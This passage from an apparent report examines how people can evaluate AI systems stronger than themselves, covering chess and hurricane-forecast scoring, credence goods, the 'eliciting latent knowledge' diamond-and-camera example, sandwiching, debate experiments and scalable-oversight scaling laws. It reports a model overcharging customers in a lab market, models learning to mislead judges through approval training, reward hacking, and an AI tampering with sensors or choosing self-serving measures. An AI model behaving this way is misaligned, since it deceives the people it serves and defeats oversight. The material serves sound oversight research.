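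Errors in the answer key can also hide an AI's lead. Suppose the key to a 100-question test is wrong on ten questions. A human expert answers 80 of the other 90 correctly. On the ten faulty questions, the expert makes the same mistake as the key eight times and gives the right answer twice. The expert therefore gets 82 questions right but scores 88. An AI that gets all 100 right scores 90. Its true lead is 18 points, but its measured lead is only 2, so with a margin of 5 the field would not count towards coverage.

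Grading by hand has the same weakness. If an AI's research plan were better than anyone at Epoch could recognise, the graders might mark it down for ignoring their usual methods. An outsider would then struggle to tell from the low grade whether the AI was behind the graders or ahead of them.

No set of tests can prove that coverage is exactly 1. Goldfeder and colleagues object that a definition based on performance requires an ever-growing set of benchmarks. Random sampling would help if there were a complete list of task families to draw from. An AI with coverage of 0.99 or less would have less than a 5 percent chance of leading in all of 299 randomly chosen families, so leading in all of them would be strong evidence of coverage above 0.99. But nobody has such a list, and evaluators don't choose fields at random. Kan and colleagues, for example, chose the fields where they expect the most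 advanced AI to matter most, and left out government and real estate.

Some tests do without a human answer key. In Marro and colleagues' mathematics benchmark, for example, people ruled only on specific errors. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) instead uses a reference model to certify test items. The most successful reference model, Qwen3-14B, certified 51 of 151 items. A few items could challenge much stronger models. It is hard to see how such a method could show whether an AI gives better legal advice than a lawyer, since that question has no formal answer for a model to certify. Chess games and storm forecasts need no answer key because they can be judged by the final position and the storm's path.

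## Judging by results in fields where AI is far ahead

Anyone can see who won a chess game or where a storm came ashore without understanding how a program chose its moves or made its forecast. Results like these have let people keep judging AI in some fields for years after it overtook them. In other fields, there are no such results, or nobody observes them.

### Chess and Go

In 1970 the best chess programs could win some tournaments but could not compete with grandmasters, so grandmasters could have measured progress by grading the programs' moves. Manheim points out in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability* that this method would have worked for decades and then failed. By the late 1990s the moves that grandmasters preferred were not always the ones that won. A decade later every engine was better than the best people, and a strange move that a grandmaster marked down might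 well have been good.

Chess engines now play each other, and their ratings come from the results. A grandmaster learns less about an engine's strength by playing it, because he or she loses whether the engine is a little better or far better. According to Manheim, games between engines showed how slowly the gap opened. Engines took about ten years to get far ahead of the best human players after Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

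Small gaps in strength take many games to measure. Under the Elo formula, an engine rated 20 points above its opponent should score 52.9 percent on average. If there are no draws, it takes about 1,200 games for that advantage to reach two standard errors. Two engines can play 1,200 fast games in a day, but in a field where each result takes a year, nobody could detect such a small difference.

Game results show that an engine is good, but not why. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to teach people some of the reasons. They extracted concepts from the neural network of AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. They kept the concepts that seemed new to human chess and that another program could learn from examples. Four grandmasters then solved puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions,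 and solved a new set of puzzles.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

Each grandmaster saw between 36 and 48 puzzles. If the three phases were equally long, the four grandmasters' combined score rose from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24, and the fourth grandmaster improved by one puzzle.

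An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, so the scores measure how well the grandmasters learned to agree with AlphaZero. They might also have learned to agree with a worse program if they had studied one. The reason to think they learned better chess is that AlphaZero wins its games.

People may be able to follow only part of such a program. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined a network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85 percent accuracy. In the deeper layers, which drive its stronger play, accuracy fell to between 50 and 65 percent.

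Winning on average is also not the same as efficiency, since a superhuman Go program still lost to a strategy that amateurs could use.

### Scoring forecasts after the storm

Judging a hurricane forecast requires measuring where the storm went, whereas the rules of chess determine who won. The US National Hurricane Center forecasts each storm's position up to five days ahead. After the season, it compares the forecasts with the "best track", its final record of the storm's path. The track error is the distance between the forecast position and the recorded one.

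Some seasons are easier to forecast than others, so the center also calculates *skill*:

skill = 100 × (*b* − *f*) / *b*

Here *f* is the error of the forecast and *b* is the error of a simple model that uses the storm's current motion and the behaviour of past storms, but no data on the current atmosphere. If the simple model misses by 200 nautical miles and the forecast misses by 56, the skill is 72 percent. The center's official two-day forecasts for the Atlantic had that much skill in 2025, according to *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026).

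That season, Google DeepMind's AI model did slightly better than the official Atlantic forecasts up to three days ahead. Its lead grew in 2026. Up to 6 September, across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific, it beat the official track forecasts by as much as 30 percent at five days and was about level with them on storm strength (Lowry, 2026, *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*).

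In October the model also did well on Hurricane Isaias. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that it pointed to the western Florida Panhandle from the start, while conventional models first pointed to Louisiana. The storm came ashore near Destin, in the Panhandle. A whole season is better evidence than one storm, but it is still a small sample. Although the center issued 240 Atlantic forecasts in 2025, the season had only 13 tropical storms, so many of the forecasts shared the same errors.

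Nobody fully understands why the model is so accurate. It uses data on a grid of 28-kilometre squares, which Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) describes as 100 times coarser than the data in traditional models. Scientists had thought that good forecasts of storm strength needed much finer detail. The center can still score the model by comparing its forecasts with what the storms did.

Scores can also expose a bad model if people measure the right thing. In 2025 an AI model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts predicted storm tracks about as well as Google DeepMind's model did, but its forecasts of storm strength were worse than a guess based on past storms. Anyone who judged it by its track forecasts alone would have trusted it too much.

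The people who keep the scores are not entirely independent of Google DeepMind. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center, compiled the 2026 figures, and Google DeepMind lists him, Cangialosi and Martinez as co-authors of its paper on the model. But the scoring rule is older than the model, and Google does not control the aircraft and satellites that locate the storms.

### Testing proteins in the laboratory

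People can test a designed protein whenever they like, without waiting for an event such as a storm. Many medicines work by binding to a particular protein in the body, and a laboratory can measure whether a new protein binds to its target without knowing how it was designed. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported evidence of binding across five targets. About 11 percent of the designs bound, according to UA.News's *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (November 2026).

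Whether 11 percent is a good result depends on the consequences of a failure. If every design has an independent 11 percent chance of binding, a laboratory that tests 40 of them has a 99 percent chance of finding at least one that works, and it can discard the failures. Engineers couldn't choose bridge designs this way, because a bridge that collapses can kill people.

Binding is also just the first requirement for a medicine. A protein can bind perfectly to its target and still be poisonous, and it takes other tests to find that out.

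### When a buyer can tell

Economists classify goods by when a buyer can judge their quality. Buyers can judge a *search good*, such as a poster, before paying for it, and an *experience good*, such as a restaurant meal, only after trying it. In *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973), Michael Darby and Edi Karni added the *credence good*, which buyers cannot judge even after using it, unless they pay for more information. Their example is the removal of an appendix, because the patient's experience after the operation is the same whether the appendix was diseased or healthy.

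Credence goods are common wherever the same expert diagnoses a problem and sells the solution. In Levy's example, a mechanic may replace brake pads too often.

AI systems can do work in all three classes:

| Task for an AI | When the user can judge it | How |
|---|---|---|
| Draw a picture for a birthday card | Before use | By looking at it |
| Find the factors of a number | Before use | By multiplying them |
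| Forecast a hurricane's track | After use | By the storm's path |
| Play chess for the user | After use | By wins and losses |
| Decide whether a car needs a new part | Not in ordinary use | The car may run either way |
| Advise an employer to reject an applicant | Not in ordinary use | The employer never sees the applicant work |

More information can move a task from one class to another. A pathologist can examine the appendix after the operation. If a drug lowers the risk of a heart attack from 4 to 3 percent, patients who stay well can't tell whether it helped them, but a trial with about 5,300 people in each group, if someone were willing to pay for it, would have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

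### Experts who can profit from a false diagnosis

Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, tested what happens when a language model sells a credence good. The experiment used a laboratory market that Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter designed in 2011, with four customers and four experts. Each customer has either a big problem or a small one, both equally likely, and only the expert can tell which. A cheap treatment costs the expert 2 points and solves only small problems, while an expensive one costs 6 and solves both kinds. A solution is worth 10 points to the customer. A customer who stays out of the market keeps 1.6.

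The experts post their prices first. When there are no further rules, they can give the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one. The table shows how much the customers and experts earned together, as a share of the most they could have earned:

| Rule | Human experts | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 61% | 37% |
| Customers can verify which treatment they got | 65% | 39% |
| Experts must solve the problem | 84% | 84% |

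With no rule, 66 percent of customers approached a human expert, but only 44 percent approached the model. Most of the human experts were honest, although about 30 percent planned to cheat at least one customer. Customers were right to be wary of the model, because it always gave the cheap treatment and charged the higher price.

Making experts liable for solving the problem removed the difference in total earnings. Liability works because customers can tell whether their problem is solved, even if they can't tell which treatment they needed. But it does not prevent overcharging. The liable model charged the higher price every time, and its customers earned less than customers of liable human experts.

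Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an old model, and Erlei instructed it to maximise the expert's earnings, so the results are weak evidence about how current models would treat customers. But in simulations with only AI agents, the model also tended to cheat when it had no stated objective.

Erlei also let human experts hand their decisions to the model and choose its objective. With no other rule, the groups earned 74 percent of the maximum when customers could see the objective, and 52 percent when they could not. Customers did better because many experts had chosen an objective that took the customers' earnings into account. The experiment guaranteed that the displayed objective was the one in the model's instructions. Outside a laboratory, customers could not check this for themselves, even afterwards.

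### Results that come too late

An AI may be right long before anyone can show it. One of Manheim's cases is an AI that detects cancers on scans where no person can see them. Suppose radiologists find cancer in 50 of 1,000 scans, and the AI flags the same 50 and ten more. Judged by the radiologists' findings, only 83 percent of its flags are correct. If eight of the ten extra patients have visible cancer a year later, the radiologists had missed those eight cancers, and 97 percent of the AI's flags were correct.

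Until then the better system has the worse score, and a hospital might reasonably reject it. Even after a year, someone has to compare the old scans with the new diagnoses, and Manheim doubts that anyone will.

Slow results are a particular problem with AI because developers replace their models so often. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a stronger successor within about two months. A five-year study of a model's medical advice would probably finish years after hospitals had stopped using that model.

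### Advice that nobody follows

Sometimes there is no result to judge by. Manheim also describes an AI that recommends a treatment doctors believe is dangerous, but which is safer and more effective than theirs. The doctors reject it, so nobody learns that it was better.

Suppose an AI and a doctor agree about 90 of 100 patients. Those 90 get the treatment both recommended, so their recovery can't show whose judgement is better. The other ten could show it, but they all get the doctor's treatment, so the hospital won't learn how the AI's advice would have worked for them, however long it keeps records.

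A randomised trial would fix this by giving the AI's treatment to some of the patients whose treatment is in dispute. Doctors could start with patients whose best treatment they are unsure of. They would be right to refuse when they are confident the treatment would do harm, but those may be the cases where the AI's recommendation reflects something they have missed.

Forecasts avoid this problem. A hurricane takes the same path whether or not anyone believes the forecast, so the center can score a model that everybody ignored. An AI can therefore build a record as a forecaster before people trust it, but this is harder when its advice changes what happens.

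The limits people place on an AI can hide its ability in the same way. Manheim notes that self-driving cars have fewer accidents than human drivers but have to obey speed limits, so nobody knows whether they would still be safer at much higher speeds.

### Good scores that miss the purpose

The most accurate hurricane forecast is not always the most useful for deciding what to do. Google DeepMind's model had much lower track errors for Hurricane Lowell in September 2026 than the official forecast. But Lowry reports that the model's early forecasts jumped around far more than the official ones. If a forecast puts a town in the storm's path in the morning, out of it at noon and back in it by evening, officials can hardly organise an evacuation.

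The center knowingly gives up some accuracy to keep its forecasts steady. Dan Brown, its operations chief, explains in eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) that individual models can change wildly from one run to the next. Specialists use their experience to decide which models fit a given storm and how to blend them.

People can score steadiness too, and Cangialosi and colleagues compare forecasts on both error and consistency. But average track error has other gaps. It gives a 50-mile miss over open ocean the same weight as one where the storm unexpectedly hits a city. People can add a measure for each gap they notice, but an AI trained to do well on all those measures may still neglect whatever they left out.

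Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, call the result of such neglect "counterfeit utility", meaning work that scores well but does not do what people wanted. They expect it to grow because computing power keeps making AI work cheaper, while the cost of checking that work depends on human time. This prediction comes from an economic model, not from measurement. It is more plausible for long projects with many unstated aims than for forecasts, which can be scored automatically.

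### The diamond and the camera

A measurement is also useless if the AI can change what the instrument shows. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with an imaginary AI that protects a diamond in a vault. Its owners can't follow the complicated machinery it operates, so they judge its plans by what the vault's camera would show. The AI searches through many plans and carries out one that is predicted to leave a diamond in the picture, whether or not the diamond is still there.

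Some of those plans keep the diamond safe. Others let a thief swap it for a fake, or put a false image in front of the camera. The picture is the same in every case. The AI may not be trying to deceive anyone, because a search for plans that produce a good picture can also find plans that involve tampering.

The owners could install more cameras and have them watch each other. Christiano and colleagues think independent sensors are a good precaution but do not want to rely on them. A capable enough AI might defeat them all, and owners who have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own AI are already in a dangerous position.

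The owners would prefer to ask the AI whether the diamond is still there. To predict what the camera will show after someone tampers with it, the AI must in some sense have information about the tampering. The owners could use simple cases where they know what happened to train a part of the AI, called a reporter, to answer questions.

But two different reporters would pass this training. One translates the AI's information about the vault into human terms, and the other predicts what a person would conclude from watching the video. Both give the right answer in simple cases. Their answers differ only when the video would fool a person, and the owners can't train on those cases because they don't know the right answers.

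### When the AI is also better at measuring

Even if an AI were better than people in every field, there would still be results to judge it by, such as where a storm comes ashore or whether a bridge stands. But the AI would also be better than people at choosing, influencing and reporting measurements, which could change how they learn about those results.

A hurricane model can do none of these things. It does not move storms or fly the aircraft that track them, and people use their judgement to draw the best track. According to Cangialosi and colleagues, the best track is a smoothed version of the storm's path and can be 5 to 10 miles or more from where the storm was known to be at a given moment. The official Atlantic forecasts for 2025 missed by an average of 20 nautical miles at 12 hours and 162 at five days. Whoever does the smoothing could therefore affect which of two good 12-hour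 forecasts looks better, but could hardly hide a bad five-day forecast.

If an AI made the forecasts and also drew the best track, it could favour itself in close comparisons without reporting anything obviously false. In other fields, an AI could favour itself by choosing how its success is measured. A medical AI could propose survival after surgery as the measure, then advise against operating on the sickest patients. The survival rate would rise even if the AI's surgical advice got no better.

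People can prevent some of this by deciding in advance what to measure, which cases to include and when to stop. The center does something similar when it scores its original forecasts even after issuing special updates. It also helps if the people who collect the measurements don't depend on the AI. None of these precautions requires anyone to match the AI's skill, but all of them require people to keep control of the measurements. That is easy with a chess engine, but it would be much harder with an AI that was better than people in every field, because it could tamper with measurements as it could with a proof checker.

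A second AI guarding the instruments would help only if it did not share the first one's weaknesses. Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to verify AI can create false confidence when both have the same weaknesses.

People can also notice large failures without instruments. If an AI forecasts that a street will stay dry and a family's living room floods, the family knows the forecast was wrong, whatever the official record shows. People's knowledge of their own condition may therefore limit how far an AI can misreport its results. But a patient whose healthy appendix was removed could not tell that the operation was unnecessary, and the family learns of the error only after the flood.

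## Experiments in which weaker judges assess stronger systems

When no measured result shows whether an AI's work is good, somebody has to judge the work itself. Researchers can measure how well people do this only if they know the correct verdict, and nobody knows it if the AI is better than everyone. They therefore study smaller gaps, in which the judges know less than the AI but someone else knows enough to check the judges' verdicts.

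### Sandwiching

Ajeya Cotra, who helped devise the diamond example, proposed such an experiment in 2021 and called it *sandwiching*. The model is more able than one group of people and less able than another. The less able group, who act as judges, work with the model to try to reach the verdicts that the more able group would reach. The more able group only scores the results, and does not help train the model or assist the judges. For example, patients could use a language model to decide what to do about a symptom, and doctors could then score their decisions.

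Cotra set Go programs aside, although they were much further ahead of people than any language model at the time. A Go program learns from wins and losses, which a computer can record, so its developers can bring out its full ability without judging its moves. Health advice has no such signal, so a person has to judge which advice is better, and the model may know more than that person.

Critics objected that a model trained on people's verdicts will produce work that looks good to those people, whether or not it is good. One compared the problem to hiring a lawyer to write a contract. The business owner knows what the business needs and the lawyer knows the law, but an owner who was also a lawyer would usually write a better contract. Businesses have had centuries to solve this problem and haven't. Cotra agreed that work that only looks good is a major worry. Sandwiching at least lets researchers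 measure it, because they can use the experts' marks to count how often the judges approved of something wrong.

Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) describes an early test in which participants chatted with an unreliable language model while answering exam questions and questions about long texts they had little time to read. As in the rainfall example, combining two imperfect sources improved the results. Participants using the model did substantially better than the model did alone, and better than they did without it.

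Many debate experiments put the judge at a disadvantage by hiding a text that the debaters can read. *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes a design in which two debaters read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words and argue for different answers to a question about it. The judge sees only quotations from the story that are certified as genuine, and would be right half the time by guessing. For comparison, other judges hear from a single adviser, who is equally likely to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. This arrangement, known as *consultancy*, stands in for ordinary training on human approval, where nobody argues against the model.

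The results up to 2024 were mixed. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reviews studies in which debate helped judges who couldn't see the text, and others in which it made little or no difference when the judges could see everything. Some of the benefit therefore probably came from debaters finding the relevant passages, which is useful but doesn't show that a judge can follow an argument that is too hard for them. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported that judges became more accurate once the debaters had practised against copies of themselves, an improvement that earlier attempts at training had not achieved.

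### Debates on unfamiliar subjects

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used judges who didn't know the subject, instead of hiding a text from them. Across five experiments, 507 people judged claims about ten scientific and technological developments, including supersonic aircraft, mirror-image molecules and pictures of black holes.

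Each question paired a true statement with a false one. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States held back an existing market by banning supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The false one was that it paid for research into such flights and decided they were not viable. Participants chose a statement, rated their confidence, read a debate and chose again. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model that newer ones have since surpassed. They argued for three rounds, each writing at most 100 words per round. Other participants instead questioned a single copy that argued for one of the two statements.

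| Method | Judges | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single adviser | 80 people | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then majority vote | 72 groups of three | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, then vote weighted by confidence | 72 groups of three | 45.8% | 65.3% |

In the debate experiment, 19 people switched to the right answer and four switched away from it, a statistically significant improvement. With a single adviser, 16 people switched to the right answer and 18 switched away. Yet average confidence rose more with the adviser, from 57 to 73 out of 100, than with the debate, from 58 to 68.

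After the debate, 53 of the 92 people were right. Guessing by coin toss would get at least that many right about 9 percent of the time, so although the debate improved people's answers, it is not clear that they ended up better than chance. The final scores for debate and for the single adviser differ by nine points, with a margin of error of about 15 points.

The adviser argued for false statements as well as true ones, so anyone who simply believed it would score about 50 percent. The result shows that people couldn't tell when the adviser was wrong, but it doesn't show that an honest adviser would be useless.

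Accuracy depended heavily on prior beliefs. Before the debate, 45 of the 92 people held a false general belief about the subject, such as that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Their accuracy rose from 20 to 44 percent after the debate, so most were still wrong. Accuracy among the other 47 rose from 62 to 70 percent.

Nobody in the 72 groups actually voted together. Carro and colleagues formed the groups afterwards from people who had read the same debate. Some improvement from voting is to be expected. If each of three people is right with probability *p*, and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

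*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

If three judges vote independently and each is right with probability *p* = 0.576, the majority is right 61 percent of the time. But voting makes things worse when *p* is below one half. At *p* = 0.44, the majority is right only 41 percent of the time. With weighted voting, groups in which most people had started with a true general belief were right 86 percent of the time, and the other groups 44 percent. Voting therefore can't replace finding judges who know something about the subject. Discussion didn't improve accuracy, which went from 63 to 62 percent when 127 people talked the debates over in small groups.

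Weaker AI models mostly did not gain from reading the debates. When given no instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 85 to 90 percent, but the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72 to 48 percent. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79 percent, which may have been chance. Most of the AI judges probably already knew many of the facts, so they had little to learn from a debate.

Panels of AI judges also corrected mistakes less often when all the judges were copies of one model. In panels of seven copies, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5 percent of the time and a wrong one only 8.6 percent of the time. In panels of different models, they gave up a correct answer 11.1 percent of the time and a wrong one 27.8 percent of the time. The judges in the mixed panels also had different personas, so the variety of models may not explain the whole difference.

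Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their questions are hard because the content is unfamiliar rather than because the reasoning is long. No experts in the fields checked the statements. The rules forbade using a search engine, but a participant with one could probably have settled the question about supersonic flights in a few minutes. Someone judging an AI's new theory of physics could not look up whether it was correct.

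### Debate as a source of training labels

Developers often train a model on another model's verdicts, so if the judge approves wrong answers, the new model learns to produce them. Elasky and colleagues tested whether debate makes a weak AI judge's verdicts more accurate. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, all with answers that a program can check.

A stronger model proposed a solution. The same model, acting as a critic, agreed or disagreed with it, and the weaker judge labelled the solution right or wrong. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its solution without a critic. Nobody told the proposer to defend something false, so this was a fairer comparison than consultancy with an assigned side.

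The score, macro-F1, averages how well the judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones, so a judge can't get a high score by approving everything.

| Stronger model (problems solved alone) | Judge (problems solved alone) | Change in score with a critic |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (61%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (29%) | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | +14.0 |
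| Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | −0.2 (not significant) |

Gemini 3 Flash could solve only one puzzle in eight, yet a critic made it much better at judging solutions. It could therefore judge solutions competently without being able to produce most of them itself. The critic mainly helped judges reject wrong solutions. In the three pairs that improved, the share of wrong solutions that the judge approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of correct ones it rejected hardly changed.

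Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right from wrong, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. In the two pairs that didn't improve, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking once it had read the critic's opinion. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. Elasky and colleagues say that five pairs are too few to establish a rule.

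Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal later added mathematics problems in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), and reported that debate helps once the weak judge is above a certain level of capability. The implications for larger gaps between judge and debaters depend on whether that level rises as the debaters improve. If it does, a judge who is good enough today could be too weak to judge better debaters.

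### Training on approval

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a model to produce answers that people rate highly. This rewards an answer for being correct only when the raters can tell whether it is correct.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared how people judged small models' work before and after the models were trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to check each answer about a long passage, and ten students had ten minutes to check each program. The training made people approve the models' work more often, but the work was correct hardly more often than before. On one version of the passage questions, people accepted 41 percent of wrong answers before the training and 65 percent afterwards. The share of wrong programs they accepted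 rose by 18 percentage points.

Those figures are now doubtful. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, reports major bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic and especially prone to *reward hacking*, in which a model earns its reward without doing what the developers wanted. Chandna and colleagues corrected one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claims. They didn't dispute that training on approval gives a model an incentive to mislead people. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, by Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), describes a similar incentive when the approval comes from users. The incentive is therefore well supported, but the 2024 figures are a poor guide to its size.

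Training with an AI judge provides cleaner evidence. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) to train a Google model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model judging its solutions. The judge could solve about two thirds of the problems itself. It judged each solution eight times, and the reward was the share of favourable verdicts. The researchers knew the correct answers but kept them out of this training, so they could tell when the judge was wrong.

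Without a critic, the model's rewards kept rising after its accuracy had started to fall, because it was learning to convince the judge instead of solving the problems. When the same model also played a critic, which earned more reward the less the judge favoured the solution, the judge remained about as good at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent with the critic and stayed near there, compared with a peak of 72.6 percent without it. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3 percent, so the critic closed about 45 percent of the gap between that and training with the weak judge alone.

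The two-point gain is small, and Kenton and colleagues consider it less important than avoiding the later decline. Developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they don't know when to stop training.

When the judge was even weaker, the model learned to exploit it sooner, but another round of debate offset this. That is encouraging for larger gaps in ability, although the judge was still a capable language model and the problems had definite answers.

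The critic could also mislead the judge. In early trials its comments became longer and longer, and it won almost every case because the judge favoured long arguments. Kenton and colleagues solved this by limiting the critic to between 50 and 150 words. But some errors take more than 150 words to explain, and a more capable AI might make more of them. The researchers think that players trained by debate will probably exploit the judge unless developers restrict them in some way.

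### How oversight changes as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to predict how well weaker models can oversee stronger ones as the gap between them grows. They treated oversight as a game between an overseer and the system it oversees, and gave each model one Elo rating for each role. As in chess, the difference between the two players' ratings predicts the overseer's chance of winning.

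They then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, which they took from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. They propose that skill at a game follows general ability between two plateaus. If *g* is general ability, the rating for one role is

- *E*₁ when *g* is at most *g*₁, because the model is not able enough to play;
- *E*₁ + *α*(*g* − *g*₁) when *g* is between *g*₁ and *g*₂;
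- *E*₂ when *g* is at least *g*₂, because further ability no longer helps.

The slope *α* is how many rating points a model gains in the game for each point of general ability. Engels and colleagues saw both plateaus in a simple game where players take turns adding one to four to a total and the first to reach 21 wins. A player who always leaves the total at 1, 6, 11 or 16 can't lose, so a model that has found this strategy can't get any better at the game.

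The effect of a larger gap therefore depends on where the stronger system is on its curve. The overseer's chances worsen as the system improves along the slope, but once it reaches the upper plateau, further improvement gives it no more advantage. The ball test with a secret coin is an extreme case, because the AI can't do better than guessing no matter how capable it becomes.

Weaker models could also oversee stronger ones in steps. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks an even stronger one. Every step has to succeed. In the invented example below, a model in either role gains one game point for each point of general ability, and the overseer is 400 game points ahead when the two models are equally able.

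| Gap in general ability | Success in one step | Success with the best number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 50% | 58% (two steps) |
| 800 | 9% | 33% (four steps) |
| 1,200 | 1% | 19% (six steps) |

Intermediate steps help a lot here, but success still falls as the gap grows. The calculation also assumes the steps are independent. If an undetected flaw in one step makes the next overseer less reliable, the true figures would be lower.

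Engels and colleagues applied this method to four games and estimated the chance of success at a gap of 400 points, using the best number of steps:

| Game | Overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which debater is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden opponent in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Detect a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep an AI contained in a simulated story | 9.4% |

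Debate has by far the highest figure, at 51.7 percent, but that is barely better than guessing, since a judge who picked a side at random would be right 50 percent of the time. In the other games a random player almost never wins, so debate's lead is weak evidence that it is the best method.

Judges got better with general ability while debaters did not, which is a more promising sign for debate. Engels and colleagues suggest that a specialised overseer might remain effective even against extremely persuasive debaters. But the debaters' results might have stayed flat because both became more persuasive and their improvements cancelled out. The finding therefore doesn't show that a judge could resist one very persuasive AI with no opponent, or two that cooperated.

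The estimates at 400 points are extrapolations, because the models' general ratings ran from 1,103 to 1,377, a gap of only 274. The estimates also assume that no model reaches a plateau. Success could level off if the stronger systems reached a plateau first, or fall faster if the overseers did. Nobody knows how many Elo points would separate people from an AI that was better at everything, and without that number the method can't be used to estimate how well people could oversee one.

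### Laboratory gaps and real ones

How researchers create the gap between judge and system affects what knowledge and skills the judge can still use. A person who hasn't read a story is as intelligent as one who has, and could close the gap by reading it. A layperson judging an argument about supersonic aircraft can still notice that an airline must have had the planes before anyone could ban their flights. A weaker AI model has usually learned from much of the same text as the stronger one.

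In all these experiments, the judges still had ordinary language and common sense, so the gaps between them and the systems were narrow in scope. An AI that was better than people in every field would be better at those too. Researchers can't easily recreate that gap, because judges who couldn't understand language couldn't follow a debate. Any conclusion about such an AI is therefore an extrapolation from narrower gaps.

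Cotra argued that some extrapolation is reasonable. If a method helps people with different levels of skill in several fields, there is no particular reason for it to stop working when the model passes the best experts. This is a good argument for a small step beyond the experts. But past that point nobody can reliably check the judges' decisions, so researchers might not notice if the method stopped working. The argument is also much weaker for an AI that is far ahead in every field because, as with track records, such an AI might be honest only when it expected experts to check its answers.

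The experiments also tend to use questions with one right answer, because researchers need something to mark the judges' answers against. According to Bowkis and colleagues, existing oversight methods assume that a single person can judge each part of a task clearly and correctly. Where experts disagree about the parts, researchers using sandwiching have no agreed verdict to compare the judges' answers with.

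None of these experiments tested what the judges knew about themselves. A participant could have reported that reading the debate gave them a headache, even without knowing whether the United States had banned supersonic flights.

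## Are people the best judges of harm to themselves? The arguments

People can usually tell that they have a headache, even if they know no medicine. Many writers have concluded that each person is the best judge of what harms him or her. A harm here is anything that makes a person's life go worse for that person, such as a burn, a lost friendship or a swindle. If these writers are right, people might still be able to judge whether an AI harms them, even if it was better than they were at everything else. But defenders of this view have meant several things by it, and some of those claims would be more likely than others to remain true if such an AI existed.

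### The house, the bridge and the shoe

In *Politics*, Aristotle asks whether ordinary citizens should elect officials and hold them to account. One objection is that only doctors can judge whether a doctor has treated a patient properly, so only people who understand government should judge those who govern. Aristotle replies that a crowd can judge as well as an expert, or better, because each member contributes something. He adds that in some crafts the maker is not the best judge of the product. The person who lives in a house judges it better than the builder, a pilot judges a rudder better than the carpenter, and a guest judges a feast better than the cook.

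The pilot draws on a related expertise, steering, to judge the rudder, while the guest can judge the meal just by eating it. But both can judge only what they notice in use. A householder will notice a draughty bedroom in the first winter, but may live for years under a rotten beam without knowing it.

The British philosopher John Stuart Mill applied the idea to a person's whole life. In *On Liberty* (1859) he argued that even the most ordinary people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can. Outsiders have to rely on general assumptions, which may be false or may not fit the case.

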